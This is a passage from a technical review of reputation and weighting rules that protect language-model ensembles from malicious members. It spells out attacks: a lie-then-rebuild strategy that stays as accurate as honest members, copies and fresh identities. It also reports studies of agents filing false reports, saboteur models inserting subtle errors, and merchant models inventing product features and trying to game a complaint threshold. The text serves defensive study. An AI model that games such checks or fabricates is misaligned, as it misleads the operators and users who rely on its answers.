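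An attacker that can react to results does lasting damage. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction*, give it a simple strategy for a constant learning rate:

1. At its starting weight $\rho$, the malicious member lies until the honest member contradicts it with a correct answer. Its weight then falls to a lower value, $g(\rho)$.
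2. At the lower weight it tells the truth until the honest member errs, which restores its weight to $\rho$.
3. It repeats this for the rest of the run.

The member spends a fraction $1-\mu$ of tasks at the higher weight and $\mu$ at the lower one. Averaging the losses gives

$$1-\mu+\mu(1-\mu)\bigl(\rho-g(\rho)\bigr)$$

per task. The last term is the extra damage, and it comes from lying when the weight is high and telling the truth when it is low. The attacker lies on a fraction $1-\mu$ of tasks, so it ends up exactly as accurate as the honest member. An operator could not identify it from its accuracy.

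Bayraktar and colleagues also prove that no strategy can push the long-run loss above $1-\mu^2$ per task. The earlier regret bound is stricter at ordinary learning rates, allowing at most $1-\mu+\eta/8$. With $\mu = 0.8$ and equal starting weights, the extra loss per 1,000 tasks in a long run is as follows.

| Learning rate | Lie-and-rebuild strategy | Limit for any strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 points | 12.5 points |
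| 0.5 | 20 points | 62.5 points |
| 2 | 61 points | 160 points |

A low learning rate protects against this attack because one lie and one recovery then change the weight very little. It doesn't help against a long build-up of reputation followed by a long run of lies, which an operator could also face.

### Falling rates and tampered records

Letting the learning rate fall over time should remove all the lasting damage if the program recomputes the weights from each member's total at the current rate, since the regret per task then tends to zero. Bayraktar and colleagues rely on a theorem for such weights when they claim that $\eta_t = \sqrt{8\ln 2/t}$ removes the damage and returns the long-run loss to $1-\mu$. The claim is false for the update they print, which multiplies the old weights by a factor that uses the current rate, so early results permanently count for more.

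A counterexample uses the same betrayal as above with better timing. Let $\mu = 0.8$, and let the malicious member tell the truth for the first 64 per cent of a long run of $T$ tasks, then lie for the rest. The learning rates over the first $n$ rounds sum to an amount proportional to $\sqrt n$. While telling the truth, the member gains log-odds on the fifth of tasks where its rival errs, in proportion to $0.2 \times 0.8\sqrt T = 0.16\sqrt T$. While lying, it loses log-odds on four fifths of tasks, in proportion to $0.8 \times (1-0.8)\sqrt T$, which is also $0.16\sqrt T$. It therefore keeps nearly all the weight almost to the end, and the ensemble loses 0.36 per task instead of 0.2. With recomputed weights, the member loses its lead after lying for 16 per cent of the run, and the average loss returns to 0.2.

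The distinction also matters when someone tampers with the results. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (Amir, Attias and colleagues, 2020) considers members whose true losses are independent from round to round, where the best member's average loss is at least $\Delta$ lower than any other's. An adversary may alter the losses that the program sees. A supplier with access to the answer key could do this, and so could malicious users whose ratings serve as feedback. The total corruption $C$ is the sum over all rounds of the largest change made to any member's loss in each round.

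If the operator knows $\Delta$, a constant rate of $\Delta/2$ is enough. To prove this, let $R$ be the expected regret on true losses.

1. A standard bound for Hedge limits the regret on the altered losses to $\ln K/\eta$ plus $\eta$ times the weighted sum of the squared differences between each member's loss and the best member's.
2. Each squared difference is at most 1, and every member except the best has a true average gap of at least $\Delta$. The weighted sum is therefore at most $R/\Delta$ in expectation.
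3. Tampering changes the regret by at most $2C$, so $R \le \ln K/\eta + 2C + \eta R/\Delta$.
4. With $\eta = \Delta/2$, the last term is $R/2$. Moving it to the left gives
$$R \le \frac{4\ln K}{\Delta} + 4C$$

For three models and $\Delta = 0.1$, this is 44 points plus four for each point of corruption, however long the run.

With the falling rate $\sqrt{\ln K/t}$ and recomputed weights, Amir and colleagues obtain a bound of the same form without knowing $\Delta$ or $C$. No rule can improve on that form, because an adversary that hides all differences for $C$ rounds makes any program lose about $C/2$ points. But the proof's constants are very large. It gives a bound of about $1744\ln K/\Delta + 32C$, which is over 19,000 points for the three models even without tampering.

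If the program applies the falling rates round by round, the damage can grow to order $C/\Delta$. Suppose two members have a gap of 0.1, and the first 20 results are falsified so that the better member always appears to lose 1 and the other nothing. If the program recomputes the weights from total losses, the better member catches up after about 220 rounds on average. If it applies the rates round by round, catching up takes about 1,800 rounds, because the false results came when the rate was highest. In simulations by Amir and colleagues, the round-by-round version did slightly better on clean data and much worse on corrupted data. An operator who expects tampering should store total losses and recompute the weights.

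### Copies and new identities

All these results take the set of members as given. An attacker who can register members freely can start with more weight and discard a bad record.

Ten copies of a model have a head start of $\ln 10/\eta$ over a single model, which is 4.6 points at $\eta = 0.5$. A rival that is better by 0.1 points per round takes 46 rounds to overcome it, but a perfect rival takes only five if the copies fail completely. Copies are therefore more useful for slanting answers slightly over a long period than for blatant sabotage.

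New identities are a bigger threat because an attacker can escape the penalty for a betrayal by abandoning the discredited member and registering another. The damage depends on the weight the program gives a newcomer. A member that joins with half the weight and always fails makes the program lose about 1.6 points at $\eta = 0.5$, as above. One that joins with 1 per cent makes it lose about 0.025 points. A thousand such members, joining one after another, would make it lose about 25.

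A low starting weight also slows honest newcomers. A newcomer that beats the incumbent by 0.1 per round needs 92 rounds to grow from 1 per cent to half the weight, and 184 rounds to grow from 0.01 per cent. Cutting the starting weight a hundredfold therefore makes an attacker's identities a hundred times less harmful but doubles the wait for an honest model. The same logarithmic trade-off appears in the theory of recommender systems, where fake accounts are a long-standing problem.

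### Limiting each member's influence

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, a 2008 letter by Resnick and Sami, describes an algorithm called the Influence Limiter. A recommender predicts how much a user will like an item, and other people's ratings of the item change that prediction one at a time. Once the user rates the item, the algorithm can calculate how far each earlier rating moved the prediction towards or away from the user's own rating. A rater gains credit for making the prediction more accurate and loses credit for making it less accurate.

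Before the next item, the program limits each rater's influence so that it can do no more damage than its credit plus a small allowance, $c/n$. No identity can then do net damage of more than $c/n$, and an attacker with $n$ identities can do no more than $c$ in total. With $c = 1$ and $n = 1{,}000$, each newcomer starts with an allowance of 0.001. The guarantee holds whatever proportion of raters are honest, and a rater that wants more influence has a reason to rate honestly.

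This credit differs from the payoff in Hedge, which depends only on the member's own answer. Under the Influence Limiter, a member that repeats an opinion already reflected in the prediction moves the prediction very little and so earns very little credit. An attacker therefore can't multiply its credit by copying one good rater.

Resnick and Sami prove that the program discards information of order $\log(n/c)$ from each genuine rater while that rater builds up credit. They also prove that every algorithm with the same guarantee must discard about as much in the worst case. Their argument uses attackers that rate at random. The program needs many ratings to distinguish an informed rater from a lucky guesser, so it has to restrict both until then. The loss grows without limit as $n$ does, so no useful recommender can be safe against an attacker with unlimited identities.

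The Influence Limiter limits a member's net damage over all items, so a member can still build a reputation and then use it to do damage. It also counts only the immediate effect of a rating, so if a false rating misleads later raters, or the algorithm that combines their ratings, the program doesn't count the resulting damage against the member responsible. Resnick and Sami consider this indirect damage a more serious problem in recommenders than in prediction markets, because the algorithm is usually well known and an attacker can predict its response.

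Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, takes on a harder problem, in which different groups may want different things from the same system. In each round, two of $N$ users have an opportunity to interact, and if both agree, each receives a payoff between $-\rho$ and $\rho$. The comparison is with what a group of honest users would have earned by always interacting with one another and never with anyone else. Over $T$ rounds, the group's total falls short of this by at most order

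$$\rho\sqrt[3]{N T^2}$$

This holds simultaneously for every group that follows the protocol, no matter what the other users do or how many there are. The theoretical model also covers users choosing among resources such as films. For an ensemble, the users could be departments with different kinds of tasks, and the resources could be the member models.

If the average user has $k$ opportunities, each dishonest user adds a loss of order $\rho k^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants and taking $\rho = 1$, that is 100 points over 1,000 opportunities. Christiano shows that no protocol can reduce the loss below order $\rho k^{1/2}$, or about 32 points, because honest users need that many bad experiences to identify a dishonest one.

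The protocol keeps a table with a probability of interaction for every pair of users, all starting at 1. After each round, a learning algorithm proposes pairs to cut apart and pairs to join. Where the two payoffs in an interaction can differ but are equal on average, the protocol also gives users a digital currency and requires

$$p_0 + \Delta\ln w_0 = p_1 + \Delta\ln w_1$$

where $p$ is a user's payoff and $w$ its wealth. The ratio $w_0/w_1$ is therefore multiplied by $\exp(p_1 - p_0)$. This is an exponential update in which the user that benefited more pays the other. Wealth never reaches zero, so a shortage of currency never blocks trade between honest users, and users who run up large debts count for less.

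These guarantees require verifiable identities, so the protocol doesn't address fake accounts the way the Influence Limiter does. It also only approves or rejects interactions that someone else proposes. Christiano notes that this suits a buyer checking one merchant's reputation but not a buyer choosing the best of hundreds. An operator choosing among models is usually closer to the second buyer. The protocol also doesn't give honest users an incentive to follow it.

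### Penalties that grow with repeated abuse

Under every reputation rule so far, the amount of good behaviour needed to offset a given amount of bad behaviour is constant. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, study what happens when language models can exploit this, and test a rule that requires more good behaviour to offset the same bad behaviour. Their reputations govern accusations instead of answers. Agents compete in a shared environment under a set of rules, and each can report others for breaking them. A successful report removes the accused agent, so a false one can eliminate a competitor.

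The three simulated environments were marketing on social media, competing chatbot services and a shared fishery. Half the agents were well behaved. The others were either copies of a Qwen model fine-tuned on unrelated bad material, such as harmful medical advice and insecure code, or models instructed to win aggressively, in some cases by abusing the reports. In the first two environments, the fine-tuned agents filed many false reports, although nobody had trained them to do so. When every report led to removal, good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the fine-tuned agents' reports were mostly accurate, perhaps because removing over-fishers served their interests.

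In the first reputation rule, RepVote, an agent with $v$ valid and $f$ false reports has a reputation of

$$\frac{2+v}{3+v+f}$$

which starts at 2/3. The reputations of everyone who reports a particular agent add up, and once the sum reaches 2/3, a small language model checks the accusation. A report from a newcomer is just enough to trigger a check.

RepVote is exploitable because it treats valid and false reports symmetrically. If a fraction $p$ of an agent's reports are false, its reputation tends to $1-p$. As long as fewer than a third are false, its reputation stays above 2/3 and the agent can trigger checks alone indefinitely. If each false report counts three times, the share of false reports must stay below one in seven, but the agent can still exploit the rule in the same way.

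The second rule, EscRepVote, penalizes each false report more than the last. The $j$-th false report adds $3j$ to the denominator, so the total penalty grows with the square of the number of false reports, while the credit from valid reports grows only in proportion to their number. An agent that files a fixed share of false reports therefore eventually falls below the reputation threshold. The table gives the maximum number of false reports an agent can file while staying above it.

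| Total reports filed | RepVote | Each false report counts three times | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 42 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 428 | 30 |

To measure performance, Ye and Steinhardt plotted the share of rule-breaking agents removed against the share of compliant agents removed as each simulation went on. They divided the area under this curve by the area expected from random removal, so a score of 1 means no better than chance. The table shows some of the results, averaged over eight runs.

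| Mechanism | Marketing, fine-tuned agents | Chatbots, fine-tuned agents | Fishery, fine-tuned agents | Chatbots, explicit instructions to abuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check every report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.36 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.62 |
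| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.83 |

Across the 12 combinations of environment and attacker, EscRepVote came first or second in 11 and beat RepVote in 10. In eight of them, it needed less checking than the rule that checks every report. Removing false reporters immediately worked best against agents that abused reports constantly, but it also removed good agents for honest mistakes, and in one case it did worse than chance. EscRepVote never removes an agent for a false report and only reduces its influence, which explains why its results were steadier but its best results were lower.

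These figures vary a lot between runs, so the small differences in the table may mean little. In a separate test with four runs per setting, the same version of EscRepVote scored 3.40 on the marketing task with fine-tuned agents, compared with 2.76 in the main experiment. Each simulation lasted only 15 rounds, too few for an agent to launder its reputation over hundreds of reports, so only the mathematics supports the case against long-term laundering.

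EscRepVote also harms honest agents, because any constant rate of error eventually drives an agent's reputation to zero. An honest agent whose reports are wrong 5 per cent of the time would fall below the threshold after about 107 reports. A system that runs for months would have to let old errors expire. The populations were fixed, so no agent could escape a bad reputation by returning under a new name and starting again at 2/3.

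Escalating penalties would stop the betrayal described earlier quite quickly. If a member's $j$-th failure overall reduced its lead by $j$ points, a 30-point lead would be gone after eight failures. But a model that is wrong on one task in five has already failed 60 times after 300 tasks, and its next honest error would reduce its lead by 61 points. Escalating penalties are therefore much better suited to conduct that honest members rarely engage in, such as filing a false accusation or fabricating a source, than to ordinary wrong answers.

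## Experiments with language-model ensembles

In 2025 and 2026, several groups assigned reputations to language models working in teams and measured whether their joint answers improved. None of the systems below uses plain exponential weights, so their results can indicate whether weighting models by past performance helps, but they don't test the regret bounds.

### Sharing credit for a team's answer

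Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, come closest to Hedge. Every member starts with a credibility score of, say, 0.5. After each question, the program multiplies the score of member $i$ by

$$1 + \eta\,c_i\,r$$

where $r$ is a reward between −1 and 1 for the team's final answer and $c_i$ is the member's contribution to that answer. In the main set-up a coordinator, itself a language model, reads the members' answers along with their scores and writes the joint answer.

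This resembles the linear rule but rewards members differently. Hedge scores each member's own answer, whereas here a member that was right gets no reward if its answer had no influence on the team.

When the members talk to one another, a language-model judge reads the conversation and estimates their contributions. When they work separately, the program uses Shapley values, which average the change in reward from adding a member's answer to each possible group of the others. The printed formula seems to go wrong with Shapley values. A saboteur that lowers the reward has a negative Shapley value, so if the team's reward is also negative, the product is positive and the saboteur's score rises. With $c_i = -0.4$ and $r = -0.5$, the score is multiplied by $1 + 0.2\eta$. Shapley values already divide up the reward, so leaving $r$ out of the update would fix this.

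The main tests used teams of five small models, three of which had instructions to insert subtle errors. GPT-4o mini scored the final answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent and, in brackets, the difference in percentage points from the same coordinator without credibility scores. With random links, six of the ten possible pairs exchange messages on each question. In a chain, the models are ordered by credibility and exchange messages only with their neighbours.

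| Members and links | School maths (GSM8K) | Maths and statistics (MMLU) | Open research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, random | 47.5 (+8) | 35.5 (+15) | 52 (+51) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, chain | 43 (+20) | 44 (+16) | 84 (+20) |
| Mistral 7B, random | 12 (+6) | 21 (+9) | 86 (+14) |
| Mistral 7B, chain | 13 (+11) | 32 (+6) | 77 (−7) |
| Qwen2.5 7B, random | 75.5 (+10.5) | 43 (+25.5) | 59 (+17) |
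| Qwen2.5 7B, chain | 60 (+10) | 52 (+10) | 90 (+5) |

Ebrahimi and colleagues report gains of 6 to 30 points, a range that omits the loss of 7 and the gain of 51. Still, the scores helped in nearly every case, even though saboteurs were in the majority. This was possible because a judge outside the team assigns the reward. If the members had rewarded one another for agreement, three coordinated saboteurs could have taken over. Majority voting came second in a comparison of methods on 100 questions, probably because saboteurs that each insert their own error rarely agree on one wrong answer.

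These comparisons switch the scores on and off without varying $\eta$, so they don't show how fast the scores should move.

Hahn, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games*, use reputations while training a pool of models. Two models answer the same instruction and the rest grade both answers from 1 to 10. The program averages the grades, weighted by the graders' reputations, and the models then learn from the preferred answers. The two contestants' reputations change by

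$$\text{step size} \times \text{score gap} \times \text{recent volatility} \times \text{reputation gap}$$

with some rescaling of the last two factors. The step size falls as training goes on.

The paper calls this an Elo-style update, after the chess rating. In chess, a strong player gains almost nothing by beating a weak one, but here the factor for the reputation gap makes an expected win count for more than a win between equals. The rule also adds to the reputation itself, whereas Hedge adds payoffs to the logarithm of the weight, so Hedge's weights spread apart much faster. A model gains reputation from its answers, but that reputation is used to weight its grades, and a model that answers well does not necessarily grade well.

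Across three pools of models and 12 benchmarks, the method beat the strongest rival training method by up to 7.4 per cent. Removing reputation from either grading or opponent matching made it less effective. But much of the gain comes from a separate part of the system, which chooses the instructions to train on. That part uses EXP3, the version of Hedge for partial feedback, so the paper applies exponential weights to instructions rather than to models.

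### Several reputation rules under the same attacks

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, ran established reputation systems against the same malicious members. Their setting is multi-agent debate, in which models propose answers to a question, may revise them after reading one another's, and then combine them. The strongest of the established rules on several tests was Beta reputation, which rates a member with $g$ good and $b$ bad results at

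$$\frac{g+1}{g+b+2}$$

A member's Beta reputation is close to its average payoff. If A, B and C from the running example have average payoffs of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, weights proportional to their Beta reputations settle at about 40, 35 and 25 per cent. Hedge at $\eta = 0.5$ gives A over 99 per cent of the weight after 100 rounds.

The flatter weights limit what a traitor can do. Suppose three malicious members out of ten build good records and then all submit the same wrong answer, while the seven honest members agree on the right one. Under Beta reputation, even with perfect records, the three can outvote the seven only if the honest members' average reputation is below about 0.43. Under Hedge at $\eta = 0.5$, each of the three needs a lead of only 1.7 points. But flat weights also make little use of members' records. On the mathematics tasks without an attack, none of the established reputation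 systems beat a plain majority vote.

MiniRep, the system that Zhang and colleagues propose, doesn't let the record alone set a member's influence. For each task it does the following:

1. It scores every proposal by its agreement with the others and by the opinion of a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Members built on the same underlying model count as one source of agreement.
2. A second, smaller network looks for signs of manipulation, such as an attempt to override instructions.
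3. The program adjusts each member's historical weight by these scores, caps the total weight of members that share an underlying model, and keeps seven of the ten members.
4. After fixing the joint answer, it updates each member's long-term quality, recent quality and record of suspicious behaviour.

None of these steps uses an answer key. The payoff therefore depends partly on agreement, so a majority could reinforce itself, as described earlier. The small model is the main protection against this. The cap on related members also deals with the head start that copies get under Hedge, but only if a registry lists which model each member runs on.

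Zhang and colleagues built teams of ten from seven models and corrupted three members in each. They tested every combination of four kinds of team, four choices of corrupted members and seven attacks, which gave 112 conditions for each set of 100 tasks. The seven baselines were a majority vote, a vote among seven random members, a single average of past quality, EigenTrust, Beta reputation, TrueSkill and Babylon, but not Hedge. The scores below are averages in per cent.

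| Task | Best baseline, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best baseline, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion labels, exact match | 21.50 | 21.75 | 19.59 | 21.16 |
| Emotion labels, partial credit | 36.42 | 34.42 | 34.87 | 33.94 |
| Competition mathematics | 59.25 | 66.75 | 54.37 | 61.95 |
| Programming | 79.50 | 77.75 | 77.92 | 78.15 |

On mathematics, MiniRep leads by 7.5 points without an attack and by 7.6 under attack. The lead therefore seems to come mostly from better screening of individual answers, since MiniRep is the only method that examines proposals before combining them. It isn't clear that its reputations resist attack any better. Zhang and colleagues say that they compare complete procedures and not their parts, so the comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of a faster or slower update.

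The mathematics result also depends on the team. MiniRep beat every baseline in 55 of 56 conditions when the team had only strong models or seven strong and three weak ones. With all-weak or random teams, it did so in 29 of 56.

Two of the attacks test the betrayal strategy from the last section. On programming tasks, with seven strong and three weak models, MiniRep beat the best baseline in five of eight such conditions, tied in two and lost one. The wins were by one to three tasks out of 100 and the loss was by three, so the results are weak evidence either way. All methods used the same stored proposals with no rounds of debate, so the experiment did not cover attacks in which a malicious member persuades the others.

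Zhang and colleagues argue that older reputation systems do not transfer to debate because only the joint answer is visible, not each member's contribution. This holds when there is no answer key, but with one, the program can score every proposal separately, as Hedge does. Public registries for AI agents lack such a key. The draft standard ERC-8004 defines a common interface for posting feedback on agents, but Zhang and colleagues say the feedback in such registries rarely rests on interactions that anyone can verify.

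### Wagers as weights

A single reputation treats all questions alike, so a medical model that does badly on law loses weight on medicine too. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, let each model choose its own weight on every question. In their system, WALLA, a member submits a prediction together with a wager $w_i$ of zero or more. The joint answer is the average of the predictions, weighted by the wagers. When the outcome arrives, the member receives

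$$\pi_i = w_i\,(s_i - b_{-i} - c\,w_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of member $i$'s prediction under a proper scoring rule, $b_{-i}$ is a benchmark computed only from the other members' predictions and wagers, and $c$ is a positive constant. In the experiments $c$ is 1/2, and for yes-or-no questions the score is $1-(p-r)^2$, the same payoff as in the running example.

The member's prediction affects its payout only through $s_i$, because neither the benchmark nor the charge $c\,w_i$ depends on it. With any positive wager, the member maximises its expected payout by maximising its expected score, and under a proper scoring rule only the honest prediction does that. Honest prediction is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the other members do and however the member arrived at its belief.

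The best wager follows from a quadratic. Let $A_i$ be the member's expected advantage, the expected value of $s_i - b_{-i}$. The expected payout is then

$$A_i\,w_i - c\,w_i^2$$

which is highest at $w_i = A_i/(2c)$ if the advantage is positive, and at zero otherwise. With $c = 1/2$, the best wager equals the expected advantage. A member that expects to beat the benchmark by 0.2 should stake 0.2, for an expected payout of 0.02. Staking 0.1 would earn 0.015, and staking 0.4 would earn nothing on average.

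Weighted-score wagering, the scheme behind the WSU rule, has no charge that grows with the square of the wager. So a member should stake as much as it can if it expects to beat the others and nothing otherwise, which makes the stakes poor weights.

### Whose expectation sets the wager

Each member estimates its own expected advantage, and an overconfident member will overestimate it. In the running example, suppose A, B and C have beliefs of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, know one another's reports, and do not revise their beliefs. Under the quadratic score, a member with belief $b$ expects to beat a rival that reports $q$ by $(b-q)^2$. This is never negative, so every member expects to do at least as well as the others, and the one that disagrees most expects the largest advantage. If the benchmark is the weighted average of the rivals' scores, the wagers settle at about 0.20 for A, 0.07 for B and 0.21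 for C, so the worst of the three models stakes the most. The correct answer is yes, but the joint answer is 0.55, lower than the 0.567 under equal weights.

A member stakes nothing only if it thinks that its rivals know something it doesn't. It has to learn this from results, and WALLA gives it what it needs. Its own payout and wager reveal its realised advantage,

$$s_i - b_{-i} = \frac{\pi_i}{w_i} + c\,w_i$$

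and therefore the wager that would have been best in hindsight. Luo and colleagues have each model train a small network to predict that wager from the model's internal state after it reads the question. So each member carries its own record, in its network, and nothing in the payout formula depends on earlier rounds.

This makes WALLA quite different from a reputation system when a member is malicious, because a bad record doesn't reduce that member's next wager. If the other members stake 0.2 in total, a saboteur can take half the weight by also staking 0.2, and it loses at most 0.22 points even if it fails completely. To prevent this, an operator would have to limit wagers to what a member has already earned, which would reintroduce a form of reputation.

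Luo and colleagues offer two benchmarks for a member's score. WALLA I uses the weighted average of the other members' scores, and WALLA II uses the score of their weighted average prediction. Suppose two rivals with equal wagers report 0 and 1. One scores 0 and the other scores 1, so the WALLA I benchmark is 0.5 whatever the outcome. A third member that reports 0.5 always scores 0.75. This gives it a guaranteed advantage of 0.25, and it gains 0.03 points without any information about the outcome. Under WALLA II the benchmark is also 0.75, so the guaranteed gain disappears. The drawback is that a member can sometimes gain more under WALLA II when a rival's prediction improves.

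Either way, the payouts need not add up to zero, so the operator may have to cover a shortfall. For scores between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most $1/(4c)$ per question, or half a point at $c = 1/2$, however many members take part. A larger $c$ lowers this limit but shrinks all the wagers.

### The link to multiplicative weights

In an appendix, Luo and colleagues connect the older wagering scheme to exponential weights. They assume that members report honestly and stake everything they have earned. Each member's score is the probability that it gave to the actual result, divided by the probability that the joint answer gave to it. A member's new weight is then

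$$w_i \times \frac{\text{member's probability for the result}}{\text{joint probability for the result}}$$

This is Bayes' rule, which is a case of exponential weights. Luo and colleagues also show that each payout equals the negative of the wager multiplied by the derivative of the joint answer's logarithmic loss with respect to that wager, so the update is approximately an exponentiated gradient step.

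With equal starting weights, the regret against the best single member is at most $\ln K$. The printed theorem extends this limit to every fixed mixture of members, which is false. The proof applies Jensen's inequality, which relates the loss of an average prediction to the average of the losses, in the wrong direction. If outcomes alternate between yes and no for 1,000 rounds, and one member always reports 0.9 while another always reports 0.1, an equal mixture has a logarithmic loss of 693 and Bayes' rule has a loss of about 1,204. The regret is 511, but the theorem's limit is 0.69.

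The error doesn't affect WALLA, which uses a different payout. The appendix also has to assume that members are honest, because its score is not proper.

### How well the wagers worked

Luo and colleagues used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, and two medical models, Aloe and BioMistral. They left the models unchanged and trained only the wager networks, on questions with known answers. No model could learn to misreport, so the experiments test the weights but not whether models report truthfully, which only the proof addresses. The strongest comparison is stacking, in which one central network receives the internal states of all the models and learns the weights directly.

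In the first tests, every member was a copy of the same model, and only one copy, chosen at random for each question, received useful information. On medical yes-or-no questions, a copy of Aloe was right 87.6 per cent of the time with the relevant abstract and 63.1 per cent without it. With four copies, accuracy was 71.7 per cent under equal weights and 87.0 per cent under WALLA I. With eight copies, it fell to 67.2 per cent under equal weights but was 87.1 per cent under WALLA I. The networks had learned to stake almost nothing when the abstract was missing.

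The forecasting test, BayesX, is harder for confidence-based methods. Luo and colleagues designed its questions so that the evidence moves the correct forecast from near 0.1 or 0.9 towards 0.5. As a result, the better-informed model gives a less confident forecast. The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint forecast and the correct one, multiplied by 100, so lower values are better.

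| Method | 4 copies | 8 copies | 12 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight by confidence | 61.4 | 68.5 | 70.8 |
| Equal weights | 25.6 | 41.1 | 48.7 |
| WALLA I | 2.2 | 5.9 | 12.6 |
| Stacking | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

WALLA does far better than equal weights, but it falls further behind stacking as the group grows, probably because the uninformed copies' small wagers add up. The networks did identify the informed copy, which always had the largest wager. By a rough calculation from the errors, that copy held well over half the weight among four copies and less than half among twelve. Hedge would not help here, because the informed copy changes with every question and all copies have about the same record.

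With four different models, the accuracies in per cent were as follows. "Calibrated" means that each model first learned to match its confidence to how often it was right.

| Questions | Best single model | Equal weights | Stacking | WALLA I | WALLA I, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams (MedMCQA) | 79.8 | 76.5 | 82.7 | 81.2 | 82.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 87.2 | 85.2 | 87.1 | 86.8 | 87.7 |
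| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 90.4 | 87.4 | 90.4 | 89.9 | 89.6 |
| Medical research, one model has the abstract | – | 76.5 | 84.8 | 82.1 | 86.2 |
| The same, and another has an irrelevant abstract | – | 74.6 | 84.4 | 81.2 | 87.2 |

WALLA comes close to stacking, which is a good result for a method without central access to the models. On general knowledge and school science, it only roughly matches Gemma, the best single model. An operator with a record of past answers could get the same accuracy from Hedge, which would have moved nearly all the weight to Gemma. Wagers are most useful when the best model changes from question to question. Luo and colleagues don't report stacking with calibrated models, so the last column doesn't show that WALLA beats stacking.

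The payouts on general knowledge raise a doubt about the incentives. All four uncalibrated models lost money on average, and for Aloe and BioMistral the loss was larger than the margin of error. Any of them could have avoided a loss by staking nothing, but the training method deliberately pushes wagers towards zero less strongly than payouts alone would, to keep members taking part. A supplier that cared about its payouts might withdraw a model like BioMistral, which would not hurt the ensemble. But Gemma also lost money on average, although that figure is very uncertain. Calibrating Gemma alone roughly halved its losses on both general knowledge and medical exams, so a supplier has a reason to correct an overconfident model.

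All the main WALLA results use $c = 1/2$. Luo and colleagues tuned a learning rate by grid search, but that rate controls how fast the wager networks train and does not correspond directly to $\eta$.

### Whether models respond to reputation at all

In the tests of credibility scores and MiniRep, researchers made the bad members misbehave. The theory of misreporting is about members that choose their reports to gain weight, and it isn't obvious that language models do this. Ye and Steinhardt's fine-tuned agents filed false reports without being told to, but that could be general misbehavior rather than an attempt to gain influence.

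Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested how models react when lying lowers their reputation. Language models acted as merchants that write product listings in a simulated market. Even with an instruction to be honest, they invented product features in 63 to 80 per cent of listings under competitive pressure. The platform never learns which features are real and sees only the complaint rate $D$, which includes some complaints from satisfied customers. It updates a reputation $r$ between 0 and 1 by

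$$r_{\text{new}} = r + \rho\,(1-r) - c\,(1+\lambda r)\max(0,\,D-\tau)$$

and keeps the result in that range. The constant $\rho$ lets a reputation recover, and $\tau$ forgives a normal level of mistaken complaints. Merchants with a better reputation sell more.

This rule updates reputations by adding and subtracting, whereas exponential weights multiply. It also punishes well-regarded merchants more, because buyers who trust a merchant are less likely to complain. With the recommended $\lambda$ of 3.6, the penalty for the same excess of complaints is 4.6 times as large at the highest reputation as at the lowest. Under WSU, by contrast, the penalty for a lie shrinks as a member's weight approaches one. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule and 96 per cent under Beta reputation, which makes no allowance for mistaken complaints. A grid search over $\lambda$ and $\tau$ led to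 about the same values as the theory. This is the closest these papers come to testing how strongly a reputation should react.

Yang and colleagues treat the merchants as models that react to the wording of a prompt, not as players who work out their best response, and their results support this. They tested two open models (Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B) and two closed ones (GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) in markets of 30 merchants over six rounds. The penalty barely changed how much the merchants made up, even when combined with a neutral note to reflect at the right moments. Merchants made up less with a different note, shown only after a fall in reputation, that told them to watch their reputation and sales and reconsider what might have reduced them. With the penalty, this note and a memory of past falls, the invented share of added features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for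 the open models and by 17 and 34 for the closed ones. Without the memory, merchants went back to inventing features once their reputation recovered.

Yang and colleagues call this self-interested honesty, because merchants restrained themselves only when lying reduced their sales. However, the wording of the pointed note may explain most of the honesty, with the penalty determining only when the merchant sees it. The design can't rule this out, because no group of merchants received the note at the same moments without also facing the penalty. Yang and colleagues also mention that when the note appeared in every round, merchants became honest even where lying carried no penalty.

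Models also kept inventing features when the prompt explained in every round that invented features lower reputation and sales. Many wrote about correcting themselves, but about half of their added features were still invented.

The models were also poor at gaming the rule. Yang and colleagues told some merchants to invent few enough features to stay just under the complaint threshold. The merchants invented far too many, 47 to 77 per cent of the features they added, and their reputations collapsed. Gaining weight under Hedge by misreporting takes much finer judgement, as the earlier three-member example showed, so models like these seem unlikely to find the best misreport by reasoning about a prompt. They date from 2024 and 2025, though, and stronger ones may calculate better. The evidence is also indirect for forecasting ensembles, because inventing product features is a different task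 from shading a probability.

A more immediate risk is that the payoff rewards fabrication. In the same study, language models acting as buyers chose between an honest listing and one with invented features. They chose the invented one at least 80 per cent of the time, and usually more often. A reputation system that takes its payoffs from a language model judge, as credibility scoring does on open research questions, could give weight to members that make things up, even if no member is trying to gain influence.

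Training on the payoff is still a risk even with models that would never work out the incentive from a prompt. In Peer Elicitation Games, where the payoff favoured honesty, ten updates changed the models' reports considerably.
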